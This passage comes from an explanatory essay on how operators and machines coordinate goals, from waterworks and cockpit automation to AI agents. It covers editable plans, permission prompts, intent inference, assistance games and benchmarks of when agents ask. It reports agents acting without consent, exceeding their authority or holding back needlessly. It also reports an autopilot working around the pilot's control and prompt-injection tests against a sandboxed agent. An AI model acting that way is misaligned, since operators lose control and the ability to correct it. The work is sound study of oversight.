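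Management by consent therefore suits actions that are hard to undo, provided waiting is safe. Management by exception suits actions where a delay could do more harm than a mistake, such as shutting a valve when a pipe bursts, but it gives the operator little protection if the machine acts before anyone has had time to read the proposal.

Consent also protects operators only if they can tell what they are agreeing to. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, because either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation would carry it out inappropriately. Although the automation needed their approval, the pilots often missed the conflict and let it proceed, especially when they were short of time. They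 were most likely to miss conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected.

### Calling a play

Approving every action takes a lot of attention, and setting limits in advance may give too little control. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed an intermediate approach, called Playbook, based on how sports teams use plays. A play is a plan shared by the operator and the machine. The operator can call it by name and leave all the details to the machine, or specify some of them.

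At the waterworks, a play called "lower the tank" might close the inlet, open the drain and stop at a chosen level. A technician in a hurry would enter only "lower the tank to 40". A technician who knew the north drain was blocked could add "use the south drain" and leave the other steps unchanged. The play would also change the controller's target so that the controller would not refill the tank while it drained.

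Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Agents*. In a simulated game of capture the flag, each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the condition, participants could send individual robots to points on the map, call automated plays, or do both.

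In the first of three experiments, the interface with plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though this slightly increased their workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how much detail participants could control and whether they could command robots singly or in groups. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight, possibly because participants were too busy to use the extra choices. The experiments used a game, which gives only a rough idea of how these interfaces would work in a real operation.

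### Feeling the machine's goal

In shared control through touch, a motor turns the steering wheel or stick towards the machine's target while the operator is holding it. The operator can feel the target, go along with it, or push harder to do something else. In a simple design, the motor's turning force is

*F* = *k*(*a* − *b*)

where *a* is the wheel angle the machine is aiming for, *b* is the actual angle, and *k* sets how strongly the machine insists. If *k* is 0.2 newton metres per degree and the machine aims 10 degrees to the left of where the driver is holding the wheel, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton metres. Doubling *k* doubles the pull. A designer would normally cap the force so that the driver can always win.

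Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) tested this kind of help in *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*. Eleven people followed a lane in a driving simulator with and without a motorized wheel that helped them steer. The help made their lane following at least 30 per cent more accurate, and either reduced the visual attention they needed by 29 per cent or let them respond 18 milliseconds faster to sounds in a second task. The driver and the machine had the same goal of staying in the lane, so these results don't show how well a driver would recognize and overcome a machine with a different goal.

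The Nagoya pilots felt a strong force too, but they could not tell from it what the autopilot was doing. The wheel moved the elevators while the autopilot moved the stabilizer, so overcoming the force on the wheel did not guarantee control of the aircraft. For an operator to direct a machine by touch, both have to act through the same control, and the machine must not use another one to work around the operator.

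### Editing an AI agent's plan

Most AI agents have no physical controls, so operators redirect them by changing text. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes a numbered plan and waits for the user to accept it. The user can edit a step directly or ask for a change in a message. For example, someone buying a laptop charger might change "search Amazon" to the manufacturer's own shop. This takes seconds before the agent starts, but fixing the mistake takes much longer after the agent has bought the wrong charger.

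While the agent works, the user can pause it and use its browser. The screen then displays a message that the user is in control, with a request to tell the agent about any changes. Control is clearer here than in the override at Nagoya because the agent stops working while the user acts. Restarting still depends on the user remembering to describe what changed.

To measure the value of this kind of help, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the human user with a language model and gave the agent 162 research questions. The agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own. It answered 51.9 per cent correctly with a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question, and 42.6 per cent with one that had no notes but ran on a stronger model.

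Not all of those gains come from directability. The simulated user with notes supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of the tasks, because the agent had not produced one. It also never got tired or bored, and its notes included a person's plan for solving the question. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper can improve an agent's results with few interruptions, since the agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how ordinary users would do. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so its accuracy alone is a poor guide to current agents.

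In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants worked with an agent in a simulated environment on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The researchers varied whether users took part in planning, in carrying out the steps, or both. Users could improve the results by repairing flawed plans and correcting errors during execution, but in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

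Taking part also imposed a high cognitive load on users and made them less confident in their decisions. It did not help them judge when to trust the outcome, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans may have misled them. This seriously limits plan editing, because a user who finds a bad plan convincing has no reason to change it.

Plans can also be too coarse to include the decision that matters, as in the aquarium task. On three of the benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan was two steps long. The 12 people in their user study often edited plans to add preferences, and most also tried to change something while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to correct a finished step and rerun the work from there.

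*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that lets the user set and change its goals. The agent's plan sits in the user's document, where the user can run one step, edit the result, and then change the remaining steps. The user can also take on a step themselves. In a study, 16 researchers working on questions from their own projects each used Cocoa for one task and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another.

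| Measure | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating for being easy to steer (out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Median rating for ease of use | 4.5 | 4 |
| Median rating for usefulness | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent reading output (%) | 54.1 | 33.6 |
| Time spent improving output (%) | 3.1 | 15.2 |

The differences in steering and in how people spent their time were statistically significant, but those in ease of use and usefulness were not. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps, about a third, and reassigned 15 to a different party. They noticed and used the extra control, but the study doesn't show that it led to better research. Feng and colleagues note that usefulness also depends on factors they couldn't control, such as how much a participant had already thought about the question.

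People also needed time to decide what to delegate. In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because the session was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, particularly strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments.

### Permission prompts and enforced limits

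An accepted plan may still lead to an action that the user would refuse, so many agents ask for permission while carrying it out, which is a form of management by consent. Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could undo them. It always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling a page. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask.

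Users disagreed about when the agent should ask for permission. Six of the 12 thought it did not need permission to put an item in a shopping cart, while two wanted more prompts than were strictly necessary. Several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to ask for a change of plan and then have to approve it. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, so they could redirect the agent when it asked.

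Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they accumulate. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. That figure is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, because most of the requests may have been fine. If 5 per cent of requests were harmful, a careful user and a careless one could both approve 93 per cent, but only the careful user would have refused all the harmful ones.

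Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This looks like a shift from consent to exception, in which users let the agent proceed and step in when something seems wrong. It may be a sensible way to save effort, but it relies on users noticing problems in time.

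Some limits need no attention once set. Magentic-UI runs its agents in containers (sealed-off software environments) and gives them a separate browser without the user's saved logins. The user can also list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any others. The agent cannot lose these limits when its software shortens the conversation, which is how Summer Yue believes her agent lost the instruction to wait. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the default protections. This is encouraging, but 24 attacks chosen by the developers are a small test.

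Enforced limits can also replace permission prompts. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to permitted files and network connections reduced prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. But these limits can't ensure that the agent's actions serve the user's purpose. For example, an agent kept out of the payroll folder but allowed to edit the project folder can still delete the wrong file there.

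### When control costs too much

Each prompt takes time, and its value depends on whether the operator will catch a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *d* the probability that the operator notices this when asked, *H* the minutes of harm a wrong action would cause, and *c* the minutes it takes to consider the request. On average, asking saves time when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

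Suppose an agent asks its operator to approve each edit, 1 per cent of the edits are wrong, and a wrong edit takes an hour to fix. Considering each request takes the operator 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes. An attentive operator who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.48 minutes per request, so the prompt is worthwhile. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to 20 per cent, the saving is only 0.12 minutes, less than the time spent considering the request. For a deletion that would take 5,000 minutes to put right, with the same 1 per cent chance of being wrong, even the tired operator saves an average of 10 minutes. Removing the prompts for trivial edits would save time and might also make the operator more alert to the deletion.

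The same reasoning applies to editing a plan or adjusting a play. Detailed control is most valuable when the operator knows something important that the machine doesn't, such as that a charger is sold only by its manufacturer. It is not worth the effort when the operator knows less than the machine about how to do the task, when mistakes are easy to reverse, or when there are so many machines that each adjustment takes attention from the others. He and colleagues similarly recommend that designers fit the amount of user involvement to the task and the user instead of using one fixed arrangement.

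When time is short, simply taking over can be better than trying to adjust the automation. Woods and Sarter heard of pilots who spent too long trying to get one automated mode to work when they could have switched to a more direct way of flying. These pilots might explain that they had not turned it off because it "didn't do what it was supposed to", so they had kept trying to make it. After the Nagoya accident, Airbus advised crews that the best way out of go-around mode was to disconnect the autopilot with its button or select another mode. It also warned that disconnecting could leave the stabilizer out of position, so crews might have to move it back themselves.

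## Machines that infer the operator's goals or ask about them

With dials, plays, prompts and editable plans, the operator has to tell the machine when the goal changes. When the waterworks technician opened the drain, a different controller could have inferred the technician's goal from that action or asked about it.

### Working backwards from actions

Intent inference is a machine's estimate of the operator's goal from the operator's actions and the situation. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. If *g* is a candidate goal and *a* is an action the machine has just observed, then

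P(*g* given *a*) = P(*a* given *g*) × P(*g*) / Σ P(*a* given *g′*) × P(*g′*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals *g′*.

Suppose the controller has two candidates, keeping the tank at 80 per cent and lowering it to 40. On an ordinary night there is a 2 per cent chance that the technician wants it lowered. The technician first calls up the water level on the screen, which technicians do 30 per cent of the time whatever they want. The probability of the lower goal becomes

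(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.02,

so the action has made no difference. The technician then opens the drain. Someone who wants a lower level does this 98 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to keep the tank at 80 does it 2 per cent of the time, to flush out sediment. The probability becomes

(0.98 × 0.02) / (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.5.

One action has raised the probability from 2 to 50 per cent, but the result depends on the assumptions about behaviour. If technicians actually flush sediment on 20 per cent of ordinary nights, the correct figure is about 9 per cent. The controller also can't infer a goal that is missing from its list, so it will treat a technician who wants the tank empty for repairs like one who wants it at 40.

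### Intent estimators in the cockpit

Military aviation programmes tried this on a large scale. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, trace the work to the early 1980s, when the US Air Force began developing a "Pilot's Associate" that would adapt displays and automation to what the pilot was trying to do. Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas each received about $40 million to build one for single-seat fighters, and both demonstrated a system in simulated missions by 1991. The US Army then spent nearly $80 million on a version for two-pilot helicopters. That programme ended in 1999 with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major programmes of this kind in at least five countries. They also consider Clippy, Microsoft's Office assistant, the most widely deployed example, although its developers had little contact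 with the military work.

These systems mostly deduced the pilot's intent from the mission plan and what the aircraft could do. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the helicopter version. Its software held a network of every task the crew could perform, with the conditions that start and end each one. The Crew Intent Estimator compared the pilots' actions with the mission plan and with templates for other tasks. For example, the sensors could not detect small-arms fire, but the estimator could infer that the crew was under attack from a pattern of evasive manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio calls. The displays would then replace route markings with threat symbols and adjust the map to show the area around the threat.

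A wrong inference could therefore remove route markings that the crew still needed. To guard against this, each pilot had four small buttons showing the inferred mission context and the highest-priority task of the pilot, the copilot and the automation. The pilot could press a button to replace the inferred task with another. Miller and Dorneich add that pilots could tell the system in flight that they did not intend to attack, so that it would stop trying to help them attack.

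Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, still considers such associates hard to correct. The operator cannot see the structure that contains their model of the operator, and their designers assumed that the operator would want to reach each goal by the built-in methods. The helicopter's buttons address only part of this criticism, because a pilot could use them to change the task but not how it was done.

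Schneider's own framework, Operationalized Intent, focuses on how the operator wants the work done. It includes constraints on execution and a hierarchy of quality goals, which the operator reorders as the situation changes. At the waterworks, the task might be to lower the tank, with the constraint that it never falls below the level the fire service needs. The quality goals might be speed, saving water and sparing the pumps. On a normal night the technician might put saving water first, but after a colleague finds a crack, speed would come first. A controller given the new ranking could then open both drains instead of one.

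To test the idea, Schneider had people operate simulated remotely piloted aircraft and rank their quality goals at several points, while events in the mission gave them reasons to change the order. An existing algorithm for predicting rankings then estimated their rankings from the data, with accuracy that Schneider calls "heuristically acceptable". This suggests that a machine can estimate an operator's priorities, but it doesn't show whether a team works better when the machine does so.

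### The assistance game

An intent estimator treats the operator as something to observe. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the person and the machine as two players in a cooperative game, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ, the robot's action *a*ᴿ, and a set of numbers *θ* describing what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions. The players' joint aim is to maximize the expected total of

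*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

where *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The robot always aims to increase the human's reward and never adopts the human's desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help them get coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for *θ*, so the robot does not have to store the whole history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most cooperative games with private information, though it can still be very hard. They also prove that doing a task as an expert normally would is not always the best way to show a robot what you want.

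Their example involves making office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer that *θ* is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

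For any *θ*, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − *θ*). Making one of each is better than making two staples when *θ* is above 41/92 and, by the same reasoning, better than making two paperclips when *θ* is below 51/92. When *θ* is between about 0.446 and 0.554, the human should therefore teach the robot by making one of each. In simulated navigation tasks, robots also learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

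The robot needs an accurate model of how the human chooses actions. If it expects an expert, it infers from one paperclip and one staple that *θ* is exactly 0.5, but if it expects a teacher, it infers only that *θ* lies somewhere in the wider range. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the human's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. In the navigation simulations, a robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same path. Expecting behaviour between these extremes worked best.

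To find the best pair of strategies, the 2016 analysis also assumes that both players can agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve the game and relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally.

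The basic game also doesn't cover the cracked tank, because in the game *θ* never changes and both players observe the state of the world. If *θ* is the water level the technician wants, it changed during the night. If *θ* is a lasting wish to keep the tank intact, it stayed the same, but the technician learned of a crack that the controller had no way to observe.

### A rule for asking

A machine that is uncertain about the goal can ask. Let *L*(*a*, *g*) be the loss from taking action *a* when the operator's goal is *g*, and let *c* be the cost of interrupting the operator. Without asking, the machine's best choice is the action with the smallest expected loss, Σ P(*g*) × *L*(*a*, *g*). If it asks and gets a correct answer, it can take the right action and lose only *c*. It should therefore ask when

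the smallest value of Σ P(*g*) × *L*(*a*, *g*) over all actions *a* > *c*

Suppose that holding the tank at 80 when the technician wants 40 adds 90 minutes of work, letting it fall when the technician wants 80 adds 30 minutes, and asking a question takes 2 minutes.

| Situation | Expected loss from holding at 80 | Expected loss from letting it fall | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain closed, 2% chance of the lower goal | 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 minutes | 0.98 × 30 = 29.4 minutes | Hold without asking |
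| Drain open, 50% chance of the lower goal | 0.5 × 90 = 45 minutes | 0.5 × 30 = 15 minutes | Ask |

If nobody answers, the controller should let the level fall, because that is the less serious mistake. The rule also works when the controller's assumptions are somewhat wrong. If technicians flush sediment so often that the true probability is 9 per cent, holding at 80 has an expected loss of about 8 minutes, so asking is still worthwhile.

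*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a version of this rule for AI agents. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the agent's next action. The agent asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's effort. Many earlier methods instead chose questions that reduced uncertainty, which doesn't always improve the action. For example, finding out whether the technician wants 40 or 39 per cent reduces uncertainty, but the controller would stop the pumps in either case.

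Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of each user's own, compared with about 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it roughly matched that agent while asking an eleventh as many questions.

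In a separate question-answering test, some of the simulated users could correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR asked these users fewer questions, since a correction can supply the same information. This makes sense if users notice the mistake and can fix it easily. The people who accepted wrong ticket prices from Magentic-UI did not know there was anything to correct, whereas the simulated users, again language models, were prompted to respond when an answer missed their intent.

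### How often AI agents ask

The rule needs reasonable probabilities, which language models do not always supply. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI system which piece to place. When asked separately, the models gave appropriately less certain estimates for vaguer instructions. They did not become less certain when other pieces also fitted the description, even when those pieces led to more errors. They also seldom acted on the uncertainty they reported, asking for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of instructions. In a study with 210 people, those who saw only the system's default message accepted 78 per cent of its wrong placements.

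DelegationBench tests whether models stop to check with the user at the right times. Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and three computer science students labelled the scenarios for comparison. At least two students agreed on 149 of the 156.

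| Model | Same response as the students (%) | Acted when the students would not (%) | Held back when the students would act (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 20.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 43.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 41.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 38.5 | 26.7 |
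| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 58.8 | 25.8 |

The students were a small group and often disagreed, so 100 per cent is the wrong benchmark for these scores. When Pochampally left one student's labels out of the reference, that student agreed with the other two on 74 to 80 per cent of scenarios.

The benchmark also includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. In 12 pairs, that feature is *L*, the harm a mistake would do. Under the asking rule, a higher *L* should lead to more questions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the highest agreement score, acted equally often in both scenarios of all 12 pairs. Other models became less likely to act as the stakes rose, by up to 65 percentage points. All ten models responded strongly to whether the user had requested the action, but hardly at all to whether other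 people would see the result. About half of the pairs meant to vary the stakes or reversibility also changed something else, so the sizes of those effects are uncertain.

To show how little an agreement score can mean, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain words, such as those suggesting risk. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the models achieved, but changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

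Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask less often during these tasks than they had recommended asking when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways. For example, the model had to think of the action itself. The drop matters because agents in AuthorizationBench that consulted the operator exceeded their authority less often.

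The wording of a question affects how useful the answer is. When a model asked a simple permission question and received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action", it acted in 117 of 120 cases. When it asked about timing (e.g. "now or tomorrow?") and received the same reply, it acted in only a third of cases, presumably because "yes" did not tell it when to act.

### The Oversight Game

An agent's question is useful only if someone is ready to respond to it. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this as a game in which the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

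| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily when forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

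Their main guarantee concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one situation. Under two conditions, if the switch benefits the agent, it cannot harm the human. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, which allows the players' expected rewards to be written as

agent's value = *Φ* + *U*ᴬ
human's value = *Φ* + *U*ᴴ

Both values contain the same quantity *Φ*. The agent's choices cannot affect *U*ᴬ, and the human's choices cannot affect *U*ᴴ. So if the agent gains by switching to acting, *Φ* must have risen. The second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that *U*ᴴ does not fall when the agent asks less. The human's value, which is the sum of *Φ* and *U*ᴴ, therefore rises too.

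The assumption that a machine's questions burden the operator overlooks that they might help operators like those Bainbridge describes stay in practice. For these operators, fewer questions could be a loss.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The guarantee then follows immediately, because anything that raises one player's value raises the other's equally. But the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe, so the guarantee assumes much of the goal alignment that an operator would want it to provide. Overman and Bayati also allow for small differences. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most *κ* per step, the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, that limit is 40, which is not very reassuring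 in a test where the penalty for stepping into lava is 50.

That test used a grid where an agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers added lava. The simulated human could recognize danger but knew nothing about the route, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching the lava. The agent asked about 28 per cent of the time, and the human oversaw about as often.

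A second test used 144 scenarios involving AI assistants, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. Two separately trained copies of a language model played the agent and the human. At risky points, the agent learned to ask 99.4 per cent of the time and the simulated human learned to oversee 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 and 2.7 per cent at safe points. However, the simulation was built so that oversight at risky points always led to a safe outcome. Real supervisors are less dependable. For example, Boeing 757 pilots approved automated actions that conflicted with their instructions.

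### Showing the operator the guess

A machine that infers a goal can display its estimate, as the helicopter's buttons did. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested whether such a display helps. In their game, a participant walks to one of several numbered stations, and an automated "fetcher" has to work out which one and bring the right tool. The goal is to use as few steps as possible.

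The fetcher uses a rough version of Bayes' rule. When the participant moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If two equally likely stations lie in opposite directions, one step towards either raises its probability to 0.5/0.525, or about 95.2 per cent, just over the 95 per cent at which the fetcher commits itself. A step that brings the participant closer to both stations leaves the probabilities unchanged.

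After exclusions, the experiment had 279 participants in three groups. One group saw the stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and the third could not see them. The groups did not differ significantly in number of steps, time taken, satisfaction or mental workload.

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharing the estimate improved people's perception of the collaboration. They base this on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. Among participants who could not see the estimate, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49 per cent of those who always saw it described deliberate attempts to influence it. This is weak evidence for an improvement that the satisfaction ratings did not show. The lack of any effect on performance is better supported, and agrees with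 two earlier studies they cite, in which people trusted machines more when the machines shared their own intentions, but results did not improve.

The task may also have left little room for improvement. Participants could see the fetcher move and could correct a wrong guess only by continuing to walk. A display might help more if the operator could correct the estimate directly, as the helicopter pilots could.

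### Negotiating the goal

Inferring a goal and asking about it both assume that the operator already has a satisfactory one. Sometimes the machine has information that should change the goal. Suppose the technician asks the controller to lower the tank to 40 per cent, but the controller has data showing that a hospital on the hill loses water pressure below 55. Obeying would leave the hospital without pressure, while holding the tank at 55 without telling the technician would leave water above the crack. In goal negotiation, the controller would report the conflict and offer alternatives, such as lowering the tank to 40 after opening a supply line from another reservoir. The technician could accept one, propose something else or insist on 40.

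To do this, the machine has to represent its goal in a form it can compare with alternatives and change, and predict what each alternative would sacrifice. The assistance game excludes this exchange because it assumes the human knows the reward from the start. In practice, people often discover what they want when they see what they would have to give up. The agents building the sepsis program would have helped most by reporting the conflict between safety and budget before writing any code.

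Negotiation also lets the machine influence the operator's choice. The technician may have no quick way to check the figure of 55 per cent, and people working with AI agents have been persuaded by plausible but wrong plans. The operator should therefore keep the final decision and have access to the data behind the machine's proposal.

### Keeping inference to a minimum

A machine that changes its target based on a guess makes an indirect mode change. Suppose the technician opens the drain to flush out sediment, and the controller infers that the technician wants a lower water level and resets its target to 40. The technician closes the drain ten minutes later and goes home. The tank is half empty when the town wakes up the next morning. A controller that made no inferences would have refilled it. When the controller infers goals, the technician has to keep track of the level, the target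 and the controller's current guess about what the technician wants.

This is a good reason to infer as little as possible, especially for machines with explicit settings. A technician can type 40 into a keypad, so having the controller guess adds little. But an AI agent told to "clear my Friday" has to infer something before it can act. REVOIR's comparison with an agent that always asked suggests that asking about every ambiguity would use up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

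The harm a wrong guess does also depends on how the machine uses it. A pilot can see that a helicopter display has switched to the wrong page and switch it back, but a user may not find out for days that an agent has deleted the meetings it was supposed to move. A machine can therefore use guesses fairly freely to choose what to display, but it should get confirmation before using one to replace a goal the operator has stated. At the waterworks, the open drain would prompt the controller to ask the technician whether to keep holding 80 per cent, and the target would stay on the screen whatever the answer. The controller would still need a rule for what to do if the technician didn't reply, and the technician would need to know that rule in advance.

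## Is goal coordination the main difficulty?

A controller that prompted the waterworks technician about the open drain would have helped, but so would several other changes. A sensor in the tank wall could have detected the crack and stopped the pumps. A technician who trusted the controller less might have checked its target first, and one who knew that three pumps were running would have understood why the level wasn't falling. A technician who still drained tanks by hand every month might have switched the pumps off out of habit.

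Each of these remedies comes from a rival account of what mainly goes wrong between people and machines: the machine's limits, badly judged trust, poor awareness of the situation, or fading skill and attention. Any of these accounts can explain many of the same accidents, so one more accident would do little to show which is right. Comparing the accounts where their predictions differ is more useful.

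### Better machines

On the capability account, most of the difficulty comes from machines that are not yet good enough. AI agents already understand requests that no software could handle in 2004, and future ones may seldom need correcting. Two predictions follow from this account but not from the coordination account. The first is that failures will become rarer as machines improve, even if designers leave the displays and controls alone. The second is that once a machine is better than a person at some job, adding the person will make the result worse.

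Experiments support the prediction about adding a person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found these papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

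Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive number in this table means the combination did better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023, all | People alone | +0.64 |
| 2020–2023, all | Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
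| 2020–2023, people better than AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| 2020–2023, AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 |
| Generative AI, all | People alone | +0.53 |
| Generative AI, where researchers also tested AI alone | Whichever did better alone | −0.35 |

Where the AI was stronger, it would have done better on average without the person. Results varied widely between experiments, though, and the last row is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis.

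The researchers also chose a measure of success for each task in advance, such as how many fake reviews the participants spotted, so the results are weak evidence about jobs in which the goal changes partway through. The experiments covered few ways of working together. In more than 95 per cent of the earlier systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job, and their average *g* of +0.22 could be due to chance. In the newer papers, dividing the work was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. If it holds up, it would be evidence for the importance of function allocation (deciding who does what) at least as much as for that of coordination.

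People and machines together can outperform either alone when they make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because their mistakes partly cancelled out. That gain depends on what each party knows, and people and models could achieve it without discussing a case.

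In reply to the capability account, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue for more collaborative machines in *No AI Is an Island*. They point to an "autonomy paradox" at the US Department of Defense, where investment in autonomous systems raised operating costs instead of lowering them. They also argue that people contribute to reliability in ways that accident statistics don't show. In a 2013 study they cite, airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five.

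The results from AuthorizationBench also count against a simple version of the capability account, because the agents that finished the most tasks were no less likely to exceed their authority. A supporter could answer, much as Ji and colleagues do, that restraint is a capability that developers can train. That may well be true, but if capability includes telling the operator about a conflict, noticing a change of plan and asking at the right time, then the capability account includes most of the coordination account.

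### Trust that matches the machine

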